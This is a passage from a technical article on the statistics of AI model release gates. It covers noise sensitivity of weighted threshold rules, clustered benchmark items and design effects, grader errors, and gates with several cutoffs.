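| 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Unequal weights give nearly the same values as equal weights as long as no item dominates. For a cutoff in the middle, Bun states that the error is of the order of the largest weight divided by the square root of the sum of squared weights. That ratio is 0.065 for the weights in the running example.

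### Whether equal weights are the worst case

The tighter bound is about 25% above the value for equal weights, and nobody knows whether any choice of weights gives a value between the two. Benjamini and colleagues conjectured that for an odd number of items and a cutoff in the middle, no weights are less stable than equal ones. Sivakanth Gopi disproved that form of the conjecture with a counterexample in 2013, and Jain, unaware of it, published another in *A Counterexample to the “Majority is Least Stable” Conjecture* (2017). *On The “Majority is Least stable” Conjecture* (Biswas and Sarkar, 2022) shows that the conjecture is true for one or three items and false for every larger odd number.

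The violations are tiny, though. With five items weighted 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and a flip rate of 0.4, the outcome changes 43.0% of the time, compared with 42.9% for equal weights. Gopi's general counterexample differs from a plain majority on only two of the 2ⁿ possible sets of results for n items, so the difference is unobservable with hundreds of items.

Kamath, Kumar and Manurangsi (2026) showed in *When Majority Fails* that the original conjecture is true for flip rates up to about 4/n² and false for almost all higher ones. With 501 items, that limit is less than one flipped item in a hundred measurements. They prefer a version that Gopi had also stated, in which no choice of weights gives a noise sensitivity above arccos(1 − 2e)/π when the cutoff is in the middle. That version was still open in April 2026.

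A related conjecture was also open in August 2026. The output of any yes/no function equals a constant plus terms for single items, pairs and larger groups, with squared coefficients that add up to one. The conjecture is that in a linear threshold function, the constant and the single-item terms always account for at least 2/π (about 0.64) of that sum. Fang and Wang (2026) proved a lower bound of 0.551 in *A Two-regime Khintchine Inequality and an Improved Bound*.

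The open question matters little to a developer choosing weights, because Peres's theorem already guarantees that with fair bits and a low flip rate, no weighting is more than about 25% worse than equal weights.

### Rules that a few errors can overturn

Other decision rules have no such guarantee. A gate that passes a candidate if the number of passed items is even computes the parity function, and any single flip reverses its decision. With 500 items and a flip rate of 0.01, the decision changes with probability (1 − 0.98⁵⁰⁰)/2, which is practically 50%.

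Some rules that look sensible are also unstable. Benjamini and colleagues identify them using the influence of each item, which is the chance that changing that item's result alone would change the decision. In a majority vote over 501 fair bits, each item has an influence of 0.036, and the squared influences add up to 0.64. They proved that if the sum of squared influences goes to zero as the number of items grows, the rule becomes so sensitive to noise that, even at a very low flip rate, the noisy results are almost no help in predicting what the decision would have been without noise.

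The converse holds for monotone rules, in which passing one more item never changes the decision from pass to fail, but it fails for parity, where every item has an influence of 1 and the squared influences add up to n.

One of the monotone examples in their paper is a majority of majorities. The rule takes the majority in each group of three items, then the majority in each group of three results, and so on until one result remains. Each layer raises a low error rate by nearly half. A flip rate of 0.01 changes the outcome 9.4% of the time with six layers (729 items) and 26% of the time with ten layers (59,049 items). With a plain majority, the outcome changes about 6.4% of the time for either number of items. The squared influences in the layered rule add up to 0.18 with six layers and 0.06 with ten.

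Giving each item very little influence does not protect a decision from noise. Among monotone rules whose items all have the same influence, those with the largest possible influence per item are the least sensitive to noise, which Benjamini and colleagues call a paradox.

With many small items, adding up the results is close to the most stable rule a developer can use. Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz (2008) proved the "majority is stablest" conjecture in *Noise stability of functions with low influences*. Among all rules that pass half the time and in which every item has little influence, none is noticeably more stable than a plain majority. A more elaborate formula for combining hundreds of results therefore can't give much more protection against random flips. Requiring a candidate to pass several weighted gates at once reduces stability only a little. For k gates on fair bits, the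 bound in *Fooling Thresholds of Halfspaces* (2026) is a constant times √(e × log k).

### What happens at a cutoff of 0.85

Peres's theorem holds for any cutoff, including 0.85 in the running example. But a candidate that guesses would average 0.5 on that suite with a standard deviation of 0.023, which puts the cutoff 15 standard deviations above its average. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent variables, the guesser passes less than once in 10⁴⁹ attempts. It almost always fails both before and after the noise, so the true chance of a changed outcome is almost zero. The theorem's limit of 0.20 at a flip rate of 0.01 is therefore correct but of no use to the developer.

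The limit can be wrong for a capable candidate. The earlier grader that reverses 3% of verdicts pulls the running example's average score below the cutoff. On a suite of 50,000 items, its errors would therefore almost always turn a pass into a fail, even though the limit, 2√e, is only 0.35. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem averages over the results of a guesser, and a candidate that passes 87% of the items has practically no weight in that average.

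The suite of 500 items shows the same effect on a smaller scale. If the grader reverses 1% of the verdicts, the decision on the running example changes 13% of the time. That is more than the 8% upper bound from Peres's proof for a gate without ties and with fair bits. Reversals lower a capable candidate's score as well as scattering it, whereas with fair bits they only scatter it.

### Pass rates other than one half

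Peres left open whether the theorem extends to items that candidates do not pass exactly half the time. Blais, O’Donnell and Wimmer (2009), in *Polynomial regression under arbitrary product distributions*, showed that it does, for a different kind of noise. Instead of reversing a result, they replace it with a fresh draw from the same distribution, so that the average score stays where it was. If this happens to each item independently with probability d, then

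**chance that the outcome changes ≤ (5/4)√d**

The items must be independent, but they can have any pass rates and can earn partial credit.

Their proof reduces the problem to one about fair bits. We draw two complete sets of results for the candidate, then toss a fair coin for each item to decide which set supplies its result. Once both sets are fixed, whether the candidate passes is a linear threshold function of the coins. Flipping a coin replaces that item's result with the one from the other set, which is a fresh draw. Peres's theorem bounds how often flipped coins change the outcome, and because the bound is the same for any two sets, it also holds on average.

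A developer could use this when replacing part of a suite. Suppose some items have leaked and the developer swaps a random share d of the items for new ones of the same kind. The last column of this table comes from the normal calculation with a correlation of 1 − d between the scores before and after the swap.

| Share of items replaced | Bound, (5/4)√d | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.13 | 0.02 |
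| 5% | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| 25% | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| 100% | 1.25 | 0.20 |

In the last row, where the developer replaces every item, the bound exceeds 1 and excludes nothing. That row is the flip probability for a fresh suite, which matters most for a release gate. For smaller replacements the bound is true but about six times too high for this candidate. The normal calculation gives a more useful number to a developer who knows the pass rates well enough to do it. The theorem is more useful as a check on the weights, since no choice of weights, however lopsided, can make a 1% replacement change more than 13% of decisions.

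That limit averages over all the results the candidate might have had before the replacement, so it does not apply to a developer who has already seen the score. For example, if a grader reverses 1% of verdicts, a recorded score of 0.868 turns into a fail about 1% of the time. A recorded score of 0.857, also above the cutoff, turns into a fail about half the time.

The theorems also require the flips or redraws to happen independently. If a change in a judge's instructions reverses its verdicts on dozens of similar items together, the bounds no longer hold.

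### Gates that a guesser rarely passes

Keller and Klein (2019), in *Biased Halfspaces, Noise Sensitivity, and Local Chernoff Inequalities*, studied linear threshold functions that almost always give the same output. They call the usual definition of noise sensitivity "not interesting" for these functions. That definition uses the covariance between the outcomes before and after the noise, which can't exceed the probability of a pass. If a gate passes a guesser one time in a million, the covariance is close to zero whatever the rule, so every such rule counts as noise sensitive.

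Keller and Klein therefore compare each rule with the maximum possible for its pass probability, P. The quantity they compare is the sum, over all items, of the squared covariance between the item's result and the decision. This sum is at most 2P² × ln(1/P) for any rule. They prove that every weighted gate with P up to one half comes within a constant factor of this maximum. Conversely, any rule that comes this close to the maximum has a strong correlation with some weighted gate. So the connection between stability and weighted voting, which Benjamini and colleagues found for balanced functions, also holds when passes are rare.

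Another of their results concerns the heaviest items. Let a be the largest weight divided by the square root of the sum of squared weights. Then the largest influence of any item is, up to constant factors,

**P × min(1, a × √ln(1/P))**

For the running example's weights and cutoff, a is 0.065 and √ln(1/P) is more than 10, so the largest influence is of the same order as P. If a guesser did pass, the result would often depend on a single safety item, because a guesser that reaches a very high cutoff almost never exceeds it by much. On 500 equally weighted items, a guesser that gets at least the required 425 passes gets exactly 425 in 82% of cases.

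The theorems still don't cover the conditions in which a release gate operates. Keller and Klein assume fair bits, so passes are rare in their model only because the cutoff is high. The candidates that developers argue about have high pass rates on individual items and true scores near the cutoff, and they pass the gate neither rarely nor almost always. The theorems also leave their constants unspecified, so a developer can't use them to calculate a flip probability, even for a guesser.

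### One heavy item

Among rules that pass a guesser half the time, the most stable is to look at one item and ignore the rest, and Minzer gives a short proof of this. The outcome of that rule changes with probability e, the flip rate, which is 1% when e is 0.01, compared with 6.4% for a majority vote. A weighted gate can turn into such a rule unintentionally. Keller and Klein mention two items weighted 4 to 3, with a cutoff in the middle of the score range. The heavier item always determines the outcome, so the lighter one has no influence even though it carries three sevenths of the weight.

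At a cutoff of 0.85, any item with a weight above 0.15 is a veto, because a candidate that fails it can't reach the cutoff even by passing everything else. Suppose the developer adds one long task to the running example, gives it a weight of 0.2, and scales down the weights of the other 500 items to total 0.8. The candidate completes the long task 86.8% of the time, so its true score is still 0.868. If it passes the task, it needs only 0.8125 on the other items, which it reaches almost every time, so the decision depends almost entirely on the long task.

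Adding the long task makes the gate much more robust to grading errors but slightly less robust to a new draw of items. If a grader reverses 1% of the verdicts, the decision changes about 1% of the time, down from 13% without the long task. If the developer draws new items, including a new long task, the probability that the decision changes is 2 × 0.868 × 0.132, or 23%, up from the original 20%. The results differ because reversing 1% of the verdicts rarely affects the heavily weighted long task, whereas drawing a new suite always replaces it.

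The effective number of items shows how far unequal weights have concentrated a suite:

**effective number of items = 1 ÷ (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)**

The effective number of items is n when all n weights are equal. If the items were independent and all had the same pass rate S, the standard error of the weighted score would be √(S(1 − S)/m), where m is the effective number.

| Suite | Items | Effective number | Heaviest item's share of the sum of squares | Flip probability on fresh items |
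|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 500 | 469 | 0.4% | 20% |
| The same, with only 10 safety items | 410 | 98 | 9% | 35% |
| The same, plus one task with weight 0.2 | 501 | 24 | 97% | 23% |

The unequal weights in the running example lose little information. Cutting the safety part to ten items while keeping its weight at 0.3 would lose far more, because the remaining 410 items would carry about as much information as 98 equally weighted ones.

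In the last row, the effective number no longer predicts the flip probability. The normal formula, given the standard error, gives 48%, more than twice the actual figure. With one dominant item, the scores fall into two clusters, one for each result of the long task, and a normal curve describes neither cluster. It makes sense to check the heaviest item's share of the sum of squares before relying on the effective number or the normal formula.

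Adding more ordinary items would not fix the gate with the long task. With ten times as many, its flip probability would stay at 23%, while the original gate's would fall from 20% to about 0.01%. The long task also makes the gate worse at stopping candidates that should fail. A weaker candidate whose pass rates are all 0.028 lower has a true score of 0.84. The original gate passes it 27% of the time, and the gate with the long task passes it 80% of the time.

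## How dependence between items changes the answer

The 20% flip probability in the running example depends on the assumption that the candidate's luck on one item is unrelated to its luck on any other. Few real suites meet this assumption. Developers often write several questions about one document, make dozens of variants from one template, or score several steps of a task inside one simulated environment, and a single grader may mark all the answers. As a result, 500 results can carry as little information as 200 independent ones, and the decision flips more often than the calculation predicts.

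### Shared ability, shared material and shared errors

Across a group of models, results on different items are correlated because strong models pass most items and weak models fail many. This dependence makes a suite reliable, since it lets the total score separate strong models from weak ones. It adds no error to a single candidate's score, because the candidate's ability is the same when it is measured again.

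Even for a single candidate, results on items that share a document, template or environment depend on each other. If the candidate misreads a contract that five questions ask about, it will probably get several of them wrong. The developer then has fewer independent observations than items.

A changed grader or a server outage can affect hundreds of otherwise unrelated items at once. The resulting error shifts the overall score, and a larger suite does not average it out.

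The correlation that matters for a release gate is the one between items within a single candidate's results. A developer who uses the correlation across models instead can badly overestimate the measurement error. On a leaderboard of very different models, two typical items might have a correlation of 0.1 simply because the strong models pass both. Applying the formula in the next part to that correlation would give a 51-fold increase in the variance of a 500-item suite's score, although none of the increase is measurement error.

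### The design effect

Suppose that the items come in clusters of m, that each item's score has variance v, and that two items in the same cluster have correlation r. A cluster's total then contains m variances, each equal to v, and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to rv:

**variance of a cluster's total = mv + m(m − 1)rv = mv × [1 + (m − 1)r]**

The clusters are independent of each other, so their variances add up. With n items in n/m clusters, dividing the sum by n² gives the variance of the average score:

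**variance of the average = (v ÷ n) × [1 + (m − 1)r]**

The factor in brackets is the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling, where it is the actual variance divided by the variance of a simple random sample. The intraclass correlation r is the share of the variance in item scores that lies between clusters. The design effect is 1 when r is 0, so the clusters don't matter, and rises to m when r is 1, so each cluster counts as one item.

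If the 500 items in the running example come from 100 documents with five items each, and r is 0.3 in every part, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2.

| | Independent items | Clusters of five, r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.0147 | 0.0218 |
| Margin in standard errors | 1.22 | 0.83 |
| Chance of passing | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Flip probability on fresh items | 20% | 33% |
| Chance that a repeat confirms a measured score of 0.868 | 81% | 72% |

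The candidate still deserves to pass, but it now fails one measurement in five.

Unequal cluster sizes increase the design effect further. The m in the formula must then be the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the number of items, which is larger than the average cluster size. If half of the 100 documents had one item each and the other half had nine each, the average would still be five, but m would be 8.2 and the design effect 3.2.

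Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives an effective number of items, here 227. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends reporting this number for safety tests, whose prompts often come from a modest number of templates, but warns that it is only a rough guide when used in other formulas. In the safety part of the running example, a candidate with a 6% failure rate would pass all 100 items 0.2% of the time if the items were independent. Replacing 100 with the effective number, 45, raises this chance to 6%. A beta-binomial model, in which each document has its own failure rate, gives 2.4% for the same correlation and average failure rate. The results differ because the effective number is designed to reproduce a variance, not the chance of a perfect score.

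### Clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap

The developer doesn't need to know r to calculate the standard error. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences. For a weighted gate it works as follows. Subtract from each item's score the average of its part, and multiply the difference by the item's weight. Add up these products within each cluster, and call the sums d₁ to dₖ for k clusters. Then

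**clustered standard error = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₖ²)**

The clustered standard error sums the deviations within each document before squaring. When a document's items tend to fail together, their deviations have the same sign and add up, whereas independent deviations partly cancel. Suppose a suite has four documents with five equally weighted items each, and the candidate passes 5, 5, 5 and 1 of them. The average is 0.8, and the weighted deviations from it sum to 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and −0.15 for the four documents. The clustered standard error is 0.17, while the simple formula, which treats items as independent, gives 0.09.

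If one environment supplies items to both the task and safety parts of the suite, the deviations of all those items belong in a single sum.

The cluster bootstrap works like the ordinary bootstrap, except that the developer draws whole clusters with replacement rather than single items. The developer keeps all the items in each cluster drawn and recalculates the pass rates from the pooled items, however many there are. Averaging the clusters' own pass rates with equal weight would be a mistake, because a document with one item would then count as much as a document with nine.

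The result depends on what the developer treats as a cluster. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) resampled whole subjects instead of single items, and the standard error for the top-ranked model rose only from 0.00402 to 0.00414. This does not show whether items in smaller groups within a subject, such as problems made from the same template, are more strongly correlated.

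The problem also remains when the developer runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same items. The formula works for paired comparisons if the developer replaces each score with the difference between the two versions' scores. Kotawala applied it this way to nine pairs of neighbouring models on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge benchmark, with its 14 subjects as clusters. The median design effect was 1.9, but for one pair it was 31.5, because most of the gap between those two models came from a few subjects. With about 860 items per subject, a correlation of 0.036 was enough to produce a design effect that large.

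### How strong the correlation is in practice

Miller calculated clustered and simple standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test where many questions refer to the same passage, the clustered error was 3.05 times the simple one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which contains the same mathematics problems in several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Squaring the ratio gives the design effect, which can be put into the formula to get an approximate r.

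Two other sources give r directly. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial equipment maintenance, generates about 45 questions from each rule. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured r on GSM-Symbolic and SWE-bench Verified. GSM-Symbolic produces many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template, and SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 software issues from 12 code repositories.

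| Benchmark | What the items share | Items per cluster | r | Design effect | Clustered ÷ simple standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repository | 42 | 0.03 | 2.4 or more | 1.5 or more |
| RACE-H | Passage | 3 | 0.09 | 1.2 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | Problem, in different languages | 10 | 0.28 | 3.5 | 1.88 |
| DROP | Passage | 16 | 0.5 | 9.3 | 3.05 |
| GSM-Symbolic, 10 variants per template | Template | 10 | 0.74 | 7.7 | 2.8 |
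| DiagnosticIQ | Rule | 45 | 0.90 | 40 | 6 |

The number of items is a poor guide to a benchmark's precision when the items are dependent. DROP's 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones, while RACE-H's 3,498 give about as much as 2,900. Miller concludes that the error bars for reading comprehension in Meta's Llama 3 report are probably too narrow. In *DiagnosticIQ*, accounting for dependence increases the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, so three leading models that score within a point of each other can't be distinguished.

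The value of r also varies between models on the same benchmark. Across 129 systems on SWE-bench Verified, Qiu found values mostly between 0.007 and 0.073. Much of this correlation comes from differences in difficulty between repositories, and adjusting for task difficulty lowers the median from 0.034 to 0.012.

Whether repositories count as clusters depends on which codebases the gate is meant to cover. If the developer wants to know how an agent will do on new codebases, another suite would contain different repositories, so the design effect applies. If the product will only ever work on those 12 repositories, every suite would cover the same ones, and differences between repositories add no error as long as each keeps its share of the tasks.

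For the same reason, the parts of a suite do not count as clusters if every version has the same number of items from each part. Qiu grouped the problems in the MATH-500 benchmark by subject and difficulty and found an r of 0.40. When each simulated test took its problems from 12 of the 35 groups, the standard deviation of the score nearly tripled, much as the formula predicted. When every test had the same mix of groups, the extra variation disappeared. In the running example, every version of the suite has 300 task, 100 safety and 100 honesty items, so differences between the parts' pass rates do not make the weighted score noisier.

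### New documents, more questions or more runs

Clustering changes the best way to spend a larger budget. With k clusters, the variance of the average can also be written as

**(v ÷ k) × [r + (1 − r) ÷ m]**

Adding questions about the same documents raises m and shrinks only the second term. Adding documents raises k and shrinks both. Suppose that the developer can afford 1,000 answers instead of 500, and that variation in the answers accounts for half of v:

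| How the developer uses 1,000 answers | Standard error | Flip probability |
|---|---|---|
| A second answer to each of the 500 items | 0.0205 | 31% |
| Five more items about each of the 100 documents | 0.0200 | 30% |
| 100 new documents with five items each | 0.0154 | 21% |

Even an unlimited number of questions about the same 100 documents would leave a standard error of 0.018, as large as the margin.

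Qiu found the same pattern on GSM-Symbolic. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. In the second case, a ten-point difference between two candidates could be noise. At an r of 0.74, going from five to ten problems per template lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%.

A developer who trims a suite to save money should therefore keep as many documents as possible and drop questions within them. But estimating r requires several items from the same cluster, so Miller advises keeping clusters whole in a subsample meant for estimating the variance. Drawing the same number of items from every source can also shift the score. In Qiu's tests on SWE-bench Verified, picking repositories with equal probability lowered the average score by three to four points because it gave small repositories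 more weight than they have in the benchmark.

Rerunning the suite on the same items does not show the effect of shared documents. The documents stay the same, so the standard error between reruns remains 0.0104, as if there were no clusters. The variance between reruns is therefore less than a quarter of what fresh sets of documents would give. Reruns can still show dependence that arises during the run, for example when an agent's early mistake in an environment spoils every later item scored there.

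### When there are few clusters

The clustered standard error and the cluster bootstrap both estimate how much clusters differ from the clusters in the suite. With few clusters, that estimate is poor and usually too low. Qiu counted how often 95% intervals from the cluster bootstrap contained the score on the full pool of problems. With 100 GSM-Symbolic problems, they did so 97% of the time when the problems came from 50 templates and 85% when they came from ten. With 40 SWE-bench tasks, the figure was 91% for eight repositories, 53% for two and zero for one. With one repository, every resample contains the same tasks, so the bootstrap estimates zero variation.

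Qiu proposes estimating r from other data, such as earlier results on the same benchmark or a pilot study, and multiplying the simple standard error by √[1 + (m − 1)r]. This raised coverage from about half to 93% on ten GSM-Symbolic templates, and coverage reached 94% to 95% on one or two SWE-bench repositories. Results from three earlier systems were nearly as useful as results from ten for planning a SWE-bench evaluation. For a new pilot, Qiu recommends using several problems from each of at least 15 sources.

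A developer who has run earlier versions on the same suite already has the necessary data. But r is specific to a model and benchmark, so a value from the previous release is safer than one from an unrelated model, and the developer should recalculate it once the candidate has been tested. The correction is less reliable for other kinds of score. When Qiu counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, the widened intervals covered the target only 76% of the time on ten templates.

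Bowyer and colleagues propose a Bayesian model instead. Each cluster has its own pass rate, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters dS and d(1 − S), where S is the overall pass rate and d controls how similar the clusters are. The correlation within clusters, r, is 1/(d + 1), so r = 0.3 corresponds to a d of about 2.3. The method draws many pairs of S and d from broad starting distributions, weights each pair by how well it predicts the observed number of passes in every cluster, and computes the interval for S from the weighted pairs.

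Bowyer and colleagues simulated small evaluations and found that only the Bayesian method's intervals contained the true rate as often as they should. Intervals based on the clustered standard error contained it too rarely. The comparison favoured the Bayesian method because the simulated data came from the model it assumes. When they simulated data from other starting distributions, the Bayesian method's coverage was still generally no worse than that of the normal approximation.

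The running example has only 20 safety documents and 20 honesty documents, so it makes sense to compare the clustered standard error with one based on an r from earlier versions and use the larger.

### When nobody recorded which items belong together

Some suites don't label which items share a document or template. If results from many systems are available, the developer can use a statistic called Q₃ to look for groups of dependent items. The developer first fits a statistical model that predicts each system's chance of passing each item from the system's ability and the item's difficulty, then subtracts the prediction from each result. Q₃ is the correlation, across systems, between the remainders for two items. It should be close to zero if the items have no extra dependence.

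*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports average values of 0.004 on the HellaSwag benchmark and 0.002 on GSM8K. On HellaSwag and ARC, about 1% of item pairs exceeded the average by more than 0.20. The paper concludes that the items are independent enough for its purpose of estimating model ability. However, an average this low can still matter for a release gate. In the running example, each item shares a document with only 4 of the other 499, so 0.8% of pairs are dependent and the average correlation over all pairs is 0.0024. This dependence raises the flip probability from 20% to 33%.

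Q₃ also misses some of the dependence that matters. If a document is hard for every model, the fitted difficulties of its items absorb that shared effect, and Q₃ reflects only the part that differs between models. A fresh suite would have other documents, which could be easier or harder, and that difference can change whether a candidate passes a fixed cutoff. Q₃ can therefore help to find the groups, but the developer should then calculate the clustered standard error from the candidate's own scores.

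*Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) follows a guideline from educational testing that flags pairs of items whose correlation is at least 0.2 above the average. With results from only 30 models, chance would often produce correlations of that size. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) instead simulates results for independent items, calculates their correlations in the same way, and flags real pairs whose correlations exceed 95% of the simulated values. In a 500-item suite, which has 124,750 pairs, this method would still flag about 6,200 pairs by chance, compared with 1,000 pairs that really share a document. Five items that are all flagged with each other are much stronger evidence of dependence than a single flagged pair.

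Another approach uses the text of the prompts to estimate dependence. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups prompts by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and uses a Bayesian model to infer the number of groups. The correction mattered most when the prompts depended strongly on each other and the groups differed in size. But a candidate's results on similar prompts may not be correlated, and its results on unrelated tasks can be, for instance when the tasks use the same faulty tool.

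Once the developer has plausible groups, they can add them to the mixed model that Keller and colleagues recommend. A term for each group captures material that is hard for every AI model, and a term for each combination of AI model and group captures material that is hard for a particular AI model. If several groupings seem plausible, the developer can repeat the calculation with each and check whether the flip probability changes much.

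### How shared material inflates alpha

Cronbach's alpha treats everything items have in common as a sign of the ability being measured. Suppose a test has two passages with five questions each, and every question's score has a variance of 1 across candidates. Questions on different passages correlate at 0.1 because of ability. Questions on the same passage correlate at 0.4, of which 0.3 comes from how well a candidate happens to understand that passage.

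The total has a variance of 10 from the single questions, 16 from the 20 pairs that share a passage (each pair counts twice), and 5 from the 25 pairs that don't. That makes 31, so

**α = 10/9 × (1 − 10/31) = 0.75**

The true scores, however, contribute only 100 × 0.1 = 10 to the variance. The correlation between this test and another with two new passages is 10/31, or 0.32. With the cutoff at the mean, 40% of candidates would get opposite decisions on the two tests, while a developer who trusted the alpha would expect 23%.

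Treating each passage as one item corrects the calculation. The two passage totals each have a variance of 13, so alpha becomes 2 × (1 − 26/31), or about 0.32.

In a longer suite, alpha can rise while the reliability falls. The near-identical candidates from earlier have true scores with a standard deviation of 0.03. If different documents are hard for different candidates, clusters of five with r = 0.3 lower the reliability from 0.81 to 0.65 but raise alpha from 0.81 to 0.84.

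Leftover correlations can also be negative, which lowers alpha instead of raising it. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) fitted a common ability to the benchmarks on a Hugging Face leaderboard. After that fit, scores on IFEval, which tests whether models follow explicit instructions, had negative leftover correlations with scores on GPQA and MuSR.

### Errors that hit every item

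Suppose that every time the provider updates the judge model, the whole weighted score shifts up or down by a random amount with standard deviation s. Two measurements made with different versions of the judge then differ for a reason that has nothing to do with the number of items:

**variance of the weighted score = s² + variance from the items and answers**

More items shrink only the second term. With s = 0.01, the running example with independent items behaves like this:

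| Items | Standard error without the shared error | Flip probability | Standard error with it | Flip probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0147 | 20% | 0.0178 | 26% |
| 5,000 | 0.0046 | 0.01% | 0.0110 | 10% |
| 50,000 | 0.0015 | practically 0 | 0.0101 | 7% |
| No limit | 0 | 0 | 0.0100 | 7% |

The shared error has the same effect as putting the whole suite in a single cluster. It gives two items a correlation of only about 0.001, which is too small to notice by comparing pairs of items.

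To reduce s, the developer has to repeat whatever the items share, here by adding judges. Averaging three judges with unrelated shifts would cut s² to a third. A shift shared by all the judges would remain, and Stanford AIMS Lab points out that agreement between the judges would not reveal it.

Repeated ratings from the same judge help much less than independent ratings. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate each answer ten times on VerifyBench, a set of answers to be marked right or wrong. The models largely repeated their mistakes, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

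Comparing the new version with the incumbent cancels a shared shift if both go through the same setup at the same time and the shift affects them equally. If the release decision uses a fixed cutoff instead, the developer can regrade a stored set of answers with every run. If their grades change, the grader has changed.

Outages need a separate calculation because they are rare and large. Suppose one run in 20 has an outage that turns a tenth of the candidate's results into failures. In those runs, the running example's score drops to about 0.78, and the candidate almost certainly fails. Its overall chance of passing is therefore 0.95 × 0.89, or 0.85, and the flip probability is 26%. Adding the outage's variance to the formula and assuming a normal distribution would overstate the flip probability as 41%, because a normal curve spreads the rare large loss over all the runs.

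### The noise theorems under dependence

The theorems on weighted votes assume independent items, but they can also apply to clustered items. Blais and colleagues proved a bound of (5/4)√d for redrawing each item with probability d. It holds for independent coordinates with any distribution, so a coordinate can be a whole document with the results of all its items. The proof is the same, except that it uses one coin toss per document instead of one per item.

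If the developer replaces a random 5% of the documents, the decision changes at most 28% of the time, however strongly the items within a document depend on each other. For the running example with clusters, the normal calculation gives 7%, compared with 5% for independent items. The 28% bound does not apply directly if the developer replaces single questions within documents instead of whole documents.

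More general theories also assume that different coordinates are independent. Mossel and colleagues define noise stability for coordinates of any kind, each of which is either kept or redrawn independently. *Product Space Models of Correlation* (Hazła, Holenstein and Mossel, 2018) allows complicated relations, but only between the old and new values of the same coordinate.

The bounds can fail when items are not independent. Suppose a suite has 501 equally weighted items and a cutoff in the middle, and a candidate always passes exactly 251 items, chosen at random each time. Each item on its own is a fair coin, as Peres's theorem requires, but the items are not independent because their total is fixed. If a grader then reverses each verdict independently with probability 0.01, the decision changes about 41% of the time, while the theorem's limit for independent items is 20%. Something similar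 happens when a team keeps adjusting a candidate until it just clears the cutoff. In the 501-item example, every arrangement of the passes is equally likely. *Agnostically learning under permutation invariant distributions* studies weighted votes on data of this kind and calls the lack of independence "a significant obstacle" for the usual methods.

Shared flips cause a different problem. Suppose a configuration error reverses every verdict in 1% of runs and does nothing in the others, so each item has a flip rate of 0.01. A candidate that passes all 500 items clears the cutoff by 0.15 and would almost never fail if flips at that rate were independent. With the configuration error, it fails 1% of the time, as does any other candidate that would otherwise pass. This failure rate is still below the theorem's limit of 20%, but a better candidate or a larger suite would not lower it.

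A shared error that affects fewer items can make a good candidate fail more often. If a server fault makes a sixth of the items in every part fail in 6% of runs, each item's flip rate is still 0.01. But the perfect candidate's score drops to 0.83 in those runs, so it fails in 6% of runs instead of 1%.

There is a limit that holds under any kind of dependence. Suppose the error-free score is M above the cutoff, and each passed item turns into a failure with probability at most e. The expected weight lost is then at most e, and the candidate fails only if it loses more than M. By Markov's inequality, which bounds how often a positive quantity can far exceed its average,

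**chance that a pass turns into a fail ≤ e ÷ M**

For the perfect candidate and e = 0.01, the limit is 6.7%, close to what the server fault causes. For a candidate with an error-free score of 0.868, it is 56%. A developer who wants a stronger guarantee has to show that the errors on different items are unrelated, or find and remove the causes they share.

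## Gates with several cutoffs and rules that allow no failures

A weighted score lets good results elsewhere offset unsafe answers. Suppose a new version of the candidate in the running example passes 92% of task items, up from 82%, but only 77% of safety items, down from 94%. Its true score barely changes, from 0.868 to 0.867, and it clears the cutoff of 0.85 about 85% of the time.

Many developers would want to reject this version. They can give each part of the suite its own cutoff and require the candidate to clear all of them. They can also keep the weighted score and add a minimum safety score, or block the release if certain failures occur even once. All of these rules stop candidates that the weighted score would let through, but they also make a good one more likely to fail because of noise.

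### When every part must pass

If the errors in the parts are independent, the chance of passing every part is the product of the chances of passing each one. A candidate that passes each of five parts 95% of the time passes all five with probability 0.95⁵, or 0.77. Two runs then give different results about 35% of the time, compared with 9.5% for a single part. To pass all five 95% of the time, the candidate needs a 99% chance on each part, which requires a margin of 2.3 standard errors instead of 1.6. That takes about twice as many items in every part.

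Here is the running example with a separate cutoff for each part:

| Part | Items | True pass rate | Cutoff | Chance of clearing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 300 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 84% |
| Safety | 100 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 96% |
| Honesty | 100 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 86% |
| All three | 500 | | | 69% |

The candidate's true scores meet the cutoff on every part, yet it fails the gate 31% of the time. Its flip probability is 43%, compared with 20% under the weighted score. The three cutoffs aren't especially strict, since their weighted average is 0.84.

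A minimum for safety alone affects the good candidate much less. If the developer keeps the weighted cutoff of 0.85 and also requires at least 90 passes on the 100 safety items, the candidate passes 87% of the time instead of 89%, and its flip probability rises only to 23%. The unsafe version from the start of this section would pass less than 1% of the time. The effect on the good candidate is small because its safety rate is well above 0.90. For a candidate with a true safety rate of 0.91, many of the outcomes would depend on whether it met the safety minimum.

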